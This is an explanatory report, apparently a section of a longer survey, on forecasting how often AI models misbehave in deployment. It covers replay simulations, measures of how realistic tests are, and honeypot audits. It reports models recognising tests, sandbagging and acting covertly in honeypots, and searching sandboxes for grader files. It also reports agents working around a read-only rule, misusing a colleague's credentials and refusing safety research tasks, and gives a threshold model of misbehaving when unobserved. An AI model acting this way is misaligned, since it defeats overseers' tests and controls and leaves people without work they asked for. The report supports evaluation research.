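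A developer can reduce this bias by multiplying the old model's real rate by the simulated change. For harassment, the simulation gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Both figures are too low, but their ratio suggests a fall of about 3%. Reducing GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by that much gives a forecast of about 54, which is much closer than 36.5 to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4. Across the nine categories with challenging prompts, the same calculation reduces the median error from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.25. It doesn't help with extremism, where the simulation missed most of the rise. The calculation was also made after the outcomes were known, so it is weaker evidence than a registered forecast.

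### The calculator-hacking forecast

Calculator hacking, the misuse of a web browser as a calculator, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have discovered it before release in a simulation of that model. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so this is a single success, and it was relatively easy because the behaviour was fairly common in GPT-5.1. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour.

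Three releases after GPT-5, the developers knew about calculator hacking and had a grader for it, but their simulation still forecast a rate of only 1.7 per 100,000 turns. The rate after release was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer forecast, though still too low by a factor of about three.

With roughly 200,000 replayed conversations, a rate of 1.7 corresponds to about three incidents. Chance could make such a small count misleading, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a way to estimate by how much. Let *a* be the number of incidents in the simulation and *b* the number in real use. The effective count is

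*k* = 1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

If the true simulated and real rates are the same, the measured rates will be within a factor of exp(1.645/√*k*) of each other about 90% of the time. With three simulated incidents and many more real ones, *k* is just under 3 and the factor is about 2.6. The approximation is rough for so few incidents, but chance can't explain a factor of 21. For extremism, with about two simulated incidents, the factor is about 3.3, so much of that error could be chance.

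### Environment error and prefix error

Calculator hacking was much rarer in the simulation, and the difference was not due to chance. The simulated environment may have differed from the real product, or GPT-5.2's users may have brought different conversations from GPT-5.4's. To separate these explanations, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' prefixes after release.

Any difference beyond chance between that replay and the real rate comes from the environment. The researchers then compared it with GPT-5.4's replay on GPT-5.2's prefixes. The model and environment are the same in both replays, so the difference comes from the prefixes. If X is GPT-5.4 and Y is GPT-5.2, the two parts multiply to give the whole error:

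r(X) / r(X → Y) = [r(X) / r(X → X)] × [r(X → X) / r(X → Y)]

The left side is the real rate divided by the forecast. The first bracket is the error due to the environment, and the second is the error due to the prefixes.

For calculator hacking, the left side is about 21. Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. If the prefixes contributed a factor of at most 2.5, the environment must have contributed at least 21/2.5, or about 8. Most of their other large errors also came mainly from the environment.

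The main suspected cause is the separate software that the researchers used at the time to generate responses, but they don't establish exactly why it suppressed calculator hacking. The behaviour depends on a browser, so even a small difference in how the model could use it might have mattered. OpenAI found no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6. With the earlier software, this would have been weak evidence that the behaviour had disappeared. It is stronger evidence now only if the new software fixed the fault that hid most cases in GPT-5.4.

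The environment and prefix errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 real turns. The simulated environment halves that rate to 10, but the old prefixes contain twice as many situations that provoke the behaviour, which brings the forecast back to the correct 20. If the developer repairs only the environment, the next forecast will be 40. So an accurate forecast doesn't show that the simulation was realistic, and improving one part of the simulation can make some forecasts worse.

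The figure of 2.5 also has limits. The researchers measured the effect of the prefixes inside the faulty environment, where calculator hacking rarely occurred. GPT-5.4's own prefixes might have made more difference in an environment where the model used its browser normally. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were also similar products released only a few months apart. Users could make quite different requests of a model with a major new tool, and repairing the environment would not correct for that.

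### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat. Wenting Zhao and colleagues built it by offering people free access to ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and collecting about a million conversations from those who agreed to share them. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams's team took 100,000 of these conversations and had the model rewrite the last response.

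Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a mean factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For most categories, the average error was less than a factor of three, even though the WildChat conversations were two or three years old and were with much weaker models.

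In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If an auditor measured 10 incidents per 100,000 turns on WildChat, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110. This is precise enough to distinguish a very rare behaviour from a common one, but a developer promising at most 20 extra incidents per 100,000 would need a much more precise estimate.

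WildChat conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its rate in real use, so old conversations can bring out a new model's own faults, including ones that the original model never showed. But Sheahan and Carroll report that raw errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents as in the other categories. Those six include calculator hacking itself, lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. The conversations contain little of the long, tool-based work that people now give to agents.

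Auditors outside the company usually can't see a model's private reasoning. OpenAI's graders use it to judge misalignment, for example to check whether the model knew that a claim was false. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the mean error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it about tripled. The smaller study by Williams and colleagues found a rise from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which was not statistically significant.

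WildChat lets an auditor compare companies using the same realistic prompts. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of them through 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of those models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to probe for serious misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs.

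That agreement is weak evidence about the gap between tests and real use, because the researchers had no real-use rates from the other companies. They also suggest that Petri's overall scores may partly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts, which would also appear in WildChat conversations. An OpenAI grader might also favour OpenAI's models. For now, the factor of 11 applies only to OpenAI's models. Another company could make the same comparison with its private conversations and publish whether the factor holds for its models.

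### Forecasts published since June 2026

OpenAI has kept publishing forecasts but has not yet added a second full check of them. In the July card for GPT-5.6, it predicted that the model would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. The significant changes it expected were a 40% rise in sexual content, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and a roughly 40% fall in harmful responses about mental health.

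The card also reports how well the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, mostly consistent with chance, and a factor of 1.5 for misalignment, where several errors were too large for chance to explain. These figures cover only error from the environment, not from any change in what people asked GPT-5.6, and the medians don't show how large the error was in the worst category.

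The software changes that prevented a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts also make the published numbers hard to compare. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 turns and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. Its forecast for GPT-5.6 was 8.6 per 100,000. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the same software, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent fall must therefore come from changes in measurement rather than an improvement in the model.

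OpenAI could roughly check its forecasts for coding agents used inside the company. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 would take more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal work found increases of similar size. The card gives no rates for this comparison, so outsiders can't calculate the remaining error. In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI forecasts behaviour only in internal Codex work, and the alignment section doesn't report how the GPT-5.6 forecasts for ChatGPT turned out.

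### Adding past errors to a new forecast

A developer can use the errors of past forecasts to put a margin around a new one. For example, the forecast for GPT-5.6 was 8.6 harassing responses per 100,000 turns. If that forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, the median past error, the real rate will be about 6 or 13 per 100,000. But half of past errors were larger than the median, so a range of 6 to 13 is far too narrow for a safety claim.

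The developer can set a 95% upper limit using how far each of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts fell below the real rate. If the error in the new forecast is like one more draw from the same source, each of the 21 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one has a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of being larger than all the others. The worst past forecast was too low by a factor of 21, so multiplying the new forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 by 21 gives an upper limit of about 180 per 100,000.

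The developer might object that the error for calculator hacking came from faulty software that has since been repaired. Without that error, 19 remain, and the largest is the factor of 3.5 for extremism. The chance that a new error would be larger than all 19 is 1 in 20, so the limit falls to about 30 per 100,000, still with nominal 95% confidence. Excluding one error has lowered the limit by a factor of six. The exclusion may be right, but dropping the worst error will always make the limit look better. To justify it, the developer should show that the repaired simulation reproduces the real rate of calculator hacking in a model that still does it.

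Both limits treat the 20 categories as separate pieces of evidence, although all 20 come from one model, one two-week period and one version of the software. A fault that makes the model use its browser differently could distort several categories at once. The next release could have a different fault that affects all of its forecasts, and more categories from GPT-5.4 would not reveal it.

There is very little evidence when it is counted by release instead of by category. It covers only three releases, and only one had forecasts made without seeing the outcomes. Even if the releases were comparable, there would be a 1 in 4 chance that the next one had a worse maximum error than any of the three. By the same reasoning, lowering that chance to 5% would take 19 earlier releases. The three are also closely related, since all are reasoning models in the same series, used in the same product over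 less than a year. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

Large errors also make a forecast harder to act on. OpenAI points out that when the simulation predicts a sharp rise in a misbehaviour, a developer who knows about past errors may wonder whether the rise is real or a fault in the simulation. A wrong judgement could lead the developer to delay a release needlessly or to release a model that misbehaves more often. The largest known errors came from the simulated environment, so the developer can look for similar faults before release by checking how closely the simulated conversations resemble real ones.

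## Scoring how realistic a test scenario is

A developer can score a scenario by how often a judge, usually a language model, recognises it as a test. If the judge recognises it easily, the model under test may do so too. A judge's failure to recognise it is reassuring only to the extent that the judge is good at spotting tests.

### Four kinds of measure

The easiest measure to collect is *spoken awareness*, the share of runs in which the model remarks that it may be in a test. A grader can count these remarks in transcripts the developer already has. The count misses runs in which the model recognizes a test without saying so. It is still only roughly a lower bound on awareness, because some remarks don't reflect a belief that the scenario is a test. Souly and colleagues counted every mention of a test, including hypothetical mentions, and found that models often went on to reason as if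 the scenario were real.

The count also depends on how much of a model's reasoning the grader can read. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in the researchers' scenarios, but they could not read its reasoning. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) could read the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only summaries from Claude Opus 4.8, and they sometimes got no reasoning from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. A low count for those last two models may partly reflect the missing text.

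Another way is to give the model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. This can reveal that the model recognized a test without mentioning it. But the question also prompts the model to look for clues it may have ignored while working, so Ahlqvist and colleagues think such answers are closer to an upper bound on awareness. The answers also depend on how inclined the model is to call any transcript a test. A model that calls everything a test will identify every test correctly, so its answers mean little unless the developer also asks it about transcripts from real use.

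Pairwise comparison, which OpenAI used to check its tool simulator, avoids that difficulty because a judge that suspects every transcript must still pick the more realistic of the two. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the test transcript as more realistic than the real one, and 50% is parity. The win rate depends heavily on which real transcripts the developer uses. A judge can easily tell a scenario about sabotaging research from a request for a recipe, no matter how realistic the simulated laboratory is.

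The developer can also train a classifier on transcripts labelled as real or test, or train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its words. Both can find patterns that a prompted model overlooks. But a classifier may rely on details that don't affect the model's behaviour, and it may fail on kinds of test that weren't in its training data. A probe may find information in the activations that the model doesn't use, or miss information stored in a form too complex for the probe to read.

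### Real, replayed and traditional conversations with GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues compared three sets of GPT-5.2 transcripts. The first came from real ChatGPT users, and the second from replaying those users' prefixes with the same model. The third came from traditional tests, including tests for scheming and for cheating on coding tasks, and ordinary mathematics and programming tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each complete transcript and classified it as real use or a test. The researchers also counted spoken awareness and "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model's overseers will check or score its work.

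| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classes the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model says that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about its oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

All three rates for the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones, so the model classed at most about 14% of the replays as tests.

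The traditional tests were easy to recognise. In its reasoning, the detector cited obvious signs such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork, which do resemble tests. The results also suggest that counting only the runs in which a model says it is being tested can greatly underestimate its ability to recognise tests. In the alignment tests, GPT-5.2 said that it was being tested in at most 26.8% of runs, while a copy of the same model identified nearly all of them as tests when asked.

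Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests, and that its private judgement always matches the detector's. In real use, where it mistakes 5.38% of conversations for tests, it misbehaves in about 19 of every 100,000. In tests that it recognises 98.9% of the time, the rate is about 0.2, so the real rate is 86 times as high. In replays, even if it took 14% for tests, the rate would be about 17 and the ratio 1.1, so recognition would account for very little of any gap between replays and real use. But the model might be better than the detector at telling tests from real use, especially if it has learned something about how its developer runs replays.

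Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, has used the spoken measure in a similar way. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, another language model searched Beam's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested. Reflection compared its own safety tests with prompts from WildChat, which stood in for deployment traffic. On most of the tests, Beam made such remarks at rates consistent with its rate on WildChat. The exception was a set of attempts to trick Beam into breaking its safety rules, where it sometimes said that the user was trying to trick it. Reflection thinks this may help Beam resist such attempts.

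Reflection reports no pairwise comparisons, so its result doesn't measure how often a model recognises a test without saying so. In a separate set of audits for dangerous behaviour, it dropped every run the judge rated as evaluation-aware, but the remaining runs could still include this silent recognition. A model's actions can also reveal that it recognises a test. During a DNA design test, Beam searched its sandbox for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. It found nothing that helped, but a grader that counts only remarks would miss such a search if the model didn't comment on it.

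### Ordinary and high-stakes tasks in a copy of Claude Code

A judge may recognise a test from the task or from the simulated environment. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran real tasks through their test software. They collected AISI staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used a language model to summarise the task in each one. An evaluator model then simulated the same tasks by playing the user and writing the tool results.

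The researchers built this software on Petri, the auditing tool, and made it imitate Claude Code. They inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied its standing instructions, its tools and the way it manages long conversations. They found that without this guidance, the evaluator could invent suspiciously convenient tools, write obviously fake results and fail to act like a realistic user.

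Judge models then read a real and a simulated session in random order, gave a short explanation and picked the one more likely to be a test. On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When asked about single transcripts instead, models called real and simulated sessions tests at similar rates. The new software also improved on standard Petri, whose transcripts Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked as more test-like in 74% of pairs.

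Some of that 62% may reflect a difference between models rather than flaws in the simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real sessions, while each judge produced the simulated sessions it judged, so Opus 4.5 could have noticed that two different models had done the work. On the other hand, AISI staff are unusual users, and near-chance accuracy on their tasks may not carry over to tasks from paying customers.

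Sabotage scenarios were still recognisable as tests when run in the same software. All the judges found them more test-like than real sessions, often citing more sensitive situations and higher stakes. This comparison can't show whether the judges were reacting to the kind of task or to signs of a test, because the real sessions contained no comparable situations, and there are almost no records of real opportunities for sabotage.

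### Making audits harder to recognise

In a Petri audit, an *auditor* model receives a short instruction about what to probe, then plays the user and the tools for the *target*, the model under test. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two ways of making the resulting scenario more realistic.

One is *critique refinement*, which uses more computing power on each of the auditor's turns. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result, and a copy of the target explains what would make it look more like real use. After the auditor revises the draft, another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that seems more likely to come from deployment. In the main version of the method, four drafts each go through two rounds of this, and a knockout tournament then selects one of the four results. The auditor uses that one in the audit, and the process repeats at the next turn.

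The other method, *DISH*, runs the target inside real agent software, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. The software supplies the target's standing instructions and tool definitions, which the auditor writes in a standard audit, as Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains. The auditor still invents the user's messages and what the tools return.

To measure realism, the researchers asked a copy of the target to compare each audit with 20 WildChat conversations and 20 real Claude Code sessions. They tested critique refinement on 149 varied audit instructions and DISH on 24 coding instructions, half of which were rewordings of the other half. The table gives the realism win rates.

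| Target | Varied audits, standard | With critique refinement | Coding audits, standard | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not in this test | not in this test | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods raised every score, but there were so few coding instructions that only the DISH gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. In the coding audits, the two methods together did better than either alone, and GPT-5.5 reached 9%. These scores are still far from parity. Even after critique refinement, Opus 4.8 picked out the real transcript in 93% of pairs.

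Unusual tasks explain only part of this. The researchers also started audits from the first user message in each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Even with the same task, the best single method scored below 20% on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, whereas AISI's judges had been close to chance on ordinary coding tasks. The newer models may be better at spotting a simulation, but the two studies also used different software, sessions and questions, so the drop can't be attributed to the models alone.

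Real materials help more in some audits than in others. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real standing instructions, tool definitions and codebases. In audits for reward hacking, where a model exploits the scoring of a task instead of doing it, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Polishing single messages seems to achieve less. In *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a study on the forum LessWrong, individual prompts became harder to distinguish from real ones, but long audits built from them did not become more realistic. In its reasoning, the judge cited the shape of the story and the harmfulness of the scenario.

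The measures can also give conflicting results for the same audits, so a developer who tracks only one can misjudge a method. In an earlier version of critique refinement, with 11 rounds of revision, Opus 4.7's average score for spoken awareness fell from 19% of the scale to under 1%. But the audits' realism win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, meaning that the model, when asked, could still pick out the audit in 89% of pairs. DISH raised win rates but left spoken awareness roughly unchanged.

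A higher win rate isn't always an improvement. For the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, the same 11 rounds raised it from 66% to 83%. Haiku ranked the audit as more realistic than the real transcript in most pairs, so anyone who reversed its answers would identify the audit 83% of the time. The audits better fit what Haiku rates as realistic, but the win rate had moved further from parity with real conversations. A developer who wants tests that match deployment should aim for 50% and treat a score well above it as a sign that the tests differ from real use.

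The judge in these experiments was also a copy of the model that had guided the revisions, so, as with OpenAI's tool simulator, a different judge might catch more. Choosing among finished audits can also inflate the score. The researchers had the auditor make several long attempts at each scenario with Sonnet 4.6, at roughly the cost of critique refinement, and picked the attempt with the best realism win rate. These attempts won 25.8% of pairs in the comparisons used to pick them, but 17.6% in comparisons the researchers had held back. For Opus 4.8, the figure fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the standard audit's 2.0%.

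Realism can also rise because the audit no longer tests what it was meant to test. A scenario without the temptation looks more like ordinary work. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore scored how closely each audit followed its instruction. Without that check, a developer could replace a recognisable test of sabotage with a realistic scenario that doesn't test for it. For GPT-5.5, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1 in a sample of 50 instructions. The cause was its advice as a critic, which took the audit's specific aim into account in about 9% of critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The gains in realism remained when the researchers looked only at instructions that the revised audits followed about as closely as the standard ones did.

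### From a realism score to a limit on the gap

A realism score can limit the gap only through an argument about contexts. Here a *context* is everything the model observes before it responds. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of tests with context *x*, and let *Q*(*x*) be its share of deployment. Suppose the model misbehaves with probability *f*(*x*) in that context, whether or not it is a test. The gap is then

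gap = Σ [*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)] *f*(*x*)

Since *f*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, the gap is largest if the model always misbehaves in contexts that are commoner in deployment and never does so elsewhere. It then equals the *total variation distance*, written *d*, which is the share of test contexts that the developer would have to replace to match the mix in deployment. The same reasoning applies in the other direction, so

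|gap| ≤ *d*

This holds even if the model recognises tests and deliberately behaves well in them, because it can recognise them only from its context. If contexts in tests and real use have the same distribution, the model can't tell them apart. The argument fails if the response depends on something outside the context, such as the software that generates the response. That appears to have happened with calculator hacking. The argument also fails if the grader counts losses instead of actions, since a sandbox can prevent the loss without changing the context.

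Pairwise accuracy gives information about *d*. Suppose the best possible judge identifies the real transcript in a share *A* of pairs. A judge who read only one of the two transcripts could be right (1 + *d*)/2 of the time, and the best judge does at least as well with both, so *d* is at most 2*A* − 1. For the other side, the distributions of real and test transcripts overlap by 1 − *d*. With probability (1 − *d*)², both transcripts come from the overlap and even the best judge has to guess. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1 − (1 − *d*)²/2. Together,

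1 − √(2 − 2*A*) ≤ *d* ≤ 2*A* − 1

If the best possible accuracy on AISI's ordinary tasks were 62%, *d* would lie between 0.13 and 0.24, and the gap could be as large as 24 percentage points, or 24,000 per 100,000. At 51%, which most people would call guessing, *d* could still be 0.02 and the gap 2,000 per 100,000. OpenAI's best tool simulator had a win rate of 49.5%. Even if no judge could do better, the gap could still be 1,000 per 100,000.

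But 62% is only what one prompted model achieved, and a better judge might have reached 80% on the same transcripts. Leaving chance aside, the result therefore supports the lower figure, that *d* is at least 0.13, and gives no upper limit. Suppose every simulated command took exactly 200 milliseconds to run and the judge never looked at the times. The judge would score 50%, although a simple program could use the times to separate the two sets perfectly and *d* would be 1. The target might look at the times even though the judge didn't. To argue that a score is close to the best possible, a developer would have to try many strong judges, including trained classifiers and people, and find that none did much better.

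The developer also needs many pairs. When accuracy is near 50%, measuring it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 9,600 independent pairs. Ahlqvist and colleagues made roughly 6,000 comparisons for each model in their main experiment, but these reused the same 149 audits and 40 real transcripts, so they contain much less information than 6,000 independent pairs. Forty transcripts also can't represent everything that people do with a model.

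Guaranteeing at most 20 extra incidents per 100,000 is far harder. The best possible accuracy would have to be no higher than 50.01%, and measuring it to within a hundredth of a percentage point would take about 96 million pairs. Long agent runs make the problem worse because small differences accumulate. If each of 30 turns is a distance of 0.02 from real use, given the turns before it, the whole transcripts could differ by as much as 0.45. This may help explain why audits were unrealistic even when their individual messages were realistic.

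The gap can be small even when the distance is large. The invented agent's clean-up tasks make up 2% of tests and 10% of real use. If nothing else differs, *d* is 0.08, which allows a gap of 8,000 per 100,000, but the difference in mix adds only about 8 per 100,000. The limit is about a thousand times too high because it allows for a model that misbehaves in every clean-up task, while this agent misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000.

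If the developer knew that the model's rate of misbehaviour never exceeds *m* in any context, the limit would shrink to *m* × *d*. With *m* at 100 per 100,000, the limit would be 8 per 100,000, almost exactly the true gap. Even with a distance of 0.24, it would be only 19 per 100,000 if *m* were 80 per 100,000. Realism scores can't supply *m* because they don't measure how often the model misbehaves. The developer has to measure that directly, both in scenarios that the model easily recognises as tests and in ones that it doesn't.

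## Comparing misbehaviour across levels of realism

Ordinary use rarely gives a model the chance to do what developers worry about most. For example, a coding agent's password rarely stops working while a colleague's is within reach. Suppose this happens in one session in 5,000, and the agent uses the colleague's password one time in ten. The agent would then use it in 2 of every 100,000 sessions. A replay of 100,000 sessions would contain about 20 such opportunities, with a 14% chance that the agent would take none of them.

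A *honeypot*, a test scenario that offers the model an apparent opportunity to misbehave, supplies what the traffic lacks. In 1,000 honeypot runs, the same agent would use the colleague's password about 100 times. The developer can turn that into a rate per session:

misbehaviour per session = share of sessions with the opportunity × misbehaviour per opportunity

Records of real use give the share of sessions with the opportunity, and the honeypot gives the rate per opportunity. But the agent may treat a honeypot differently from a real opportunity. If it uses the password in 30% of real opportunities, the true rate is 6 per 100,000 sessions, three times the forecast.

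*Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals, partly because artificial honeypots are less informative when a model can recognise them. Models that recognise a honeypot can still misbehave, though. The same post describes tests by Apollo Research in which Meta's model Muse Spark called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and still acted covertly and underperformed on purpose.

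### Honeypots added to real sessions

A developer can make a honeypot harder to recognise by placing it at the end of real work. Igor Ivanov and David Demitri Africa (2026) do this in LURE, which replays recorded agent sessions and adds one request that tests the model's alignment. In an online comment, Ivanov says he could make these tests indistinguishable from production data. But a single request can't bring out behaviour that takes several turns to develop.

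Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used 100 Claude Code sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real coding sessions. For each session and scenario, a language model chose a natural place to cut the session. From there, an auditor model simulated the user and the tools for up to three further exchanges. They tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3 on the same 100 sessions in three scenarios, for a total of 900 audits. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the three models.

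| Scenario | Opportunity | Audits with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's credentials | The agent's own login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | 1–6% |
| Only questions | The user asks how or why, but never asks for a change | 6–31% |
| Locked file | The task needs a change to a read-only file | 87–94% |

To check realism, a judge compared 90 of the audits with 30 other real sessions and picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. The real sessions that the audits continued won 43% of their comparisons, so parity in this set is 43% rather than 50%. Audits that the auditor invented from scratch won only 29%. DeepSeek V4 Flash was both auditor and judge, and the 90 audits came from only ten sessions, so a stronger judge might still tell the continuations from real work.

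The table gives rates per audit, not per opportunity. In several of the audits about a colleague's credentials, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credentials. If only 20 of 100 audits had revealed them, six misuses would mean a rate of 30% per opportunity. In that case, a developer who multiplied the 6% per-audit rate by the share of real sessions with the opportunity would get a forecast five times too low.

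The locked-file rates have a different problem, which is that an agent might reasonably mistake the read-only error for a fault and fix it. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the scenario with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped getting round the protection entirely, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits. In one of these, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and then looked for a way to work around it. The sessions and the opportunity stayed the same, so the written rule probably caused the fall in rates.

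The grader's definition of misbehaviour also matters. A person checked a sample of the "only questions" audits, and the results implied that he would have accepted only about 55% of the grader's flags. Where they disagreed, the agent had changed only comments or documents, which the written definition counted as misbehaviour but he did not.

These continuations are still a selected sample of real work. Lim and Neo excluded sessions that other researchers had labelled as containing misbehaviour, although an agent may be more likely to go wrong after an earlier mistake. The recorded work also came entirely from Claude models, while the models under test came from other companies. A model might notice that it hadn't written the earlier turns and behave differently.

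### Opportunities to sabotage safety research

Not every honeypot can start from a real session. Souly and colleagues had to invent the scenarios for their tests of sabotage inside an AI company. They varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether that model worked alone or with a user. A scenario might ask the tested model to create training data that makes a model less inclined to preserve itself. The tested model could sabotage the project by deliberately doing the work badly.

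The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed cases of sabotage. Most of the automated grader's false alarms were runs in which the model gave a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best one. The researchers think the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario, but can't completely rule out sabotage.

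Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research. They objected, for example, to weakening a model's self-preservation or to taking part in their own training. They sometimes refused in real use too, as when Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't help format text for the researchers' own report. A model that openly refuses a task has no opportunity to secretly sabotage it, so the models had fewer opportunities for sabotage than there were runs.

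The auditor could also change the test. It was instructed to "get the target model to sneakily sabotage the task", and it sometimes turned an ordinary task into a questionable one. For example, it changed a project to improve a model's mathematics into one to teach the model to do pupils' homework for them, which some models refused. Giving the model more reason for sabotage also had a drawback, because Opus 4.5 became more suspicious when the research would change the tested model itself.

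The result covers a limited set of research tasks and doesn't cover other kinds of sabotage, such as hiding a flaw in code. As Lim and Neo explain, a later AISI test suite by Kirk, Souly and colleagues gives the model artificial records of sabotage to continue. This measures whether a model will carry on with sabotage, which may be more common than starting it.

### The same opportunity at several levels of realism

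A single honeypot rate doesn't show whether the rate would change if the scenario were more realistic. To find out, the developer can present the same task and the same opportunity to misbehave at several levels of realism. For the locked file, an auditor could invent the whole project at the lowest level, add the real product's standing instructions and tools at the second, add a real codebase at the third, and continue a real session at the highest. The read-only error and the user's request would stay the same throughout.

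The developer assigns tasks to levels at random, or runs every task at every level. Without this precaution, the more realistic levels might also get the easier tasks. The developer then compares the misbehaviour rates and fits a trend. For a rare behaviour, a simple choice is

log *p* = *a* + *bR*

where *p* is the misbehaviour rate, *R* is the realism win rate, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the data. A positive *b* means that the model misbehaves more often as the tests become more realistic.

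Suppose that the misbehaviour rate *p* is 0.50% at a win rate of 5%, 0.70% at 15%, 0.98% at 25% and 1.37% at 35%. It grows by a factor of 1.4 for every ten-point increase in the win rate. If the trend continues to parity at 50%, the misbehaviour rate in deployment will be about 2.3%.

That forecast assumes that the trend keeps the same shape beyond the highest level tested, that the win rate measures the features the model responds to, and that real opportunities resemble the one in the test. The data can't confirm these assumptions. Another model could have the same four rates in tests and then misbehave in 20% of real opportunities, because no test had reduced its suspicion enough.

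Such a threshold could arise if a model weighs the benefit of misbehaving against the risk of being caught. Let *G* be what it gains by misbehaving in real use, *L* what it loses by misbehaving in a test, and *t* the probability it gives to being in a test. Misbehaving pays only if

(1 − *t*)*G* > *tL*, or equivalently *t* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose a model misbehaves only when the expected gain from misbehaving in real use exceeds the expected loss from misbehaving in a test. If the loss is nine times the gain, the model misbehaves only when it thinks the probability that it is being tested is below 10%. More realistic scenarios could lower that probability from 90% to 20% without changing its behaviour. A trend fitted to those results would be flat, and the developer would wrongly forecast no increase in misbehaviour in deployment if the probability fell below 10% there. More runs at the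 same levels of realism would only make the wrong forecast look more precise.

A developer can best protect against a threshold by testing at a level of realism that matches deployment, which removes the need to extrapolate. The continuations by Lim and Neo came close to that level, at least by their judge's ratings. For sabotage inside an AI company, there isn't yet enough real use to define a match.

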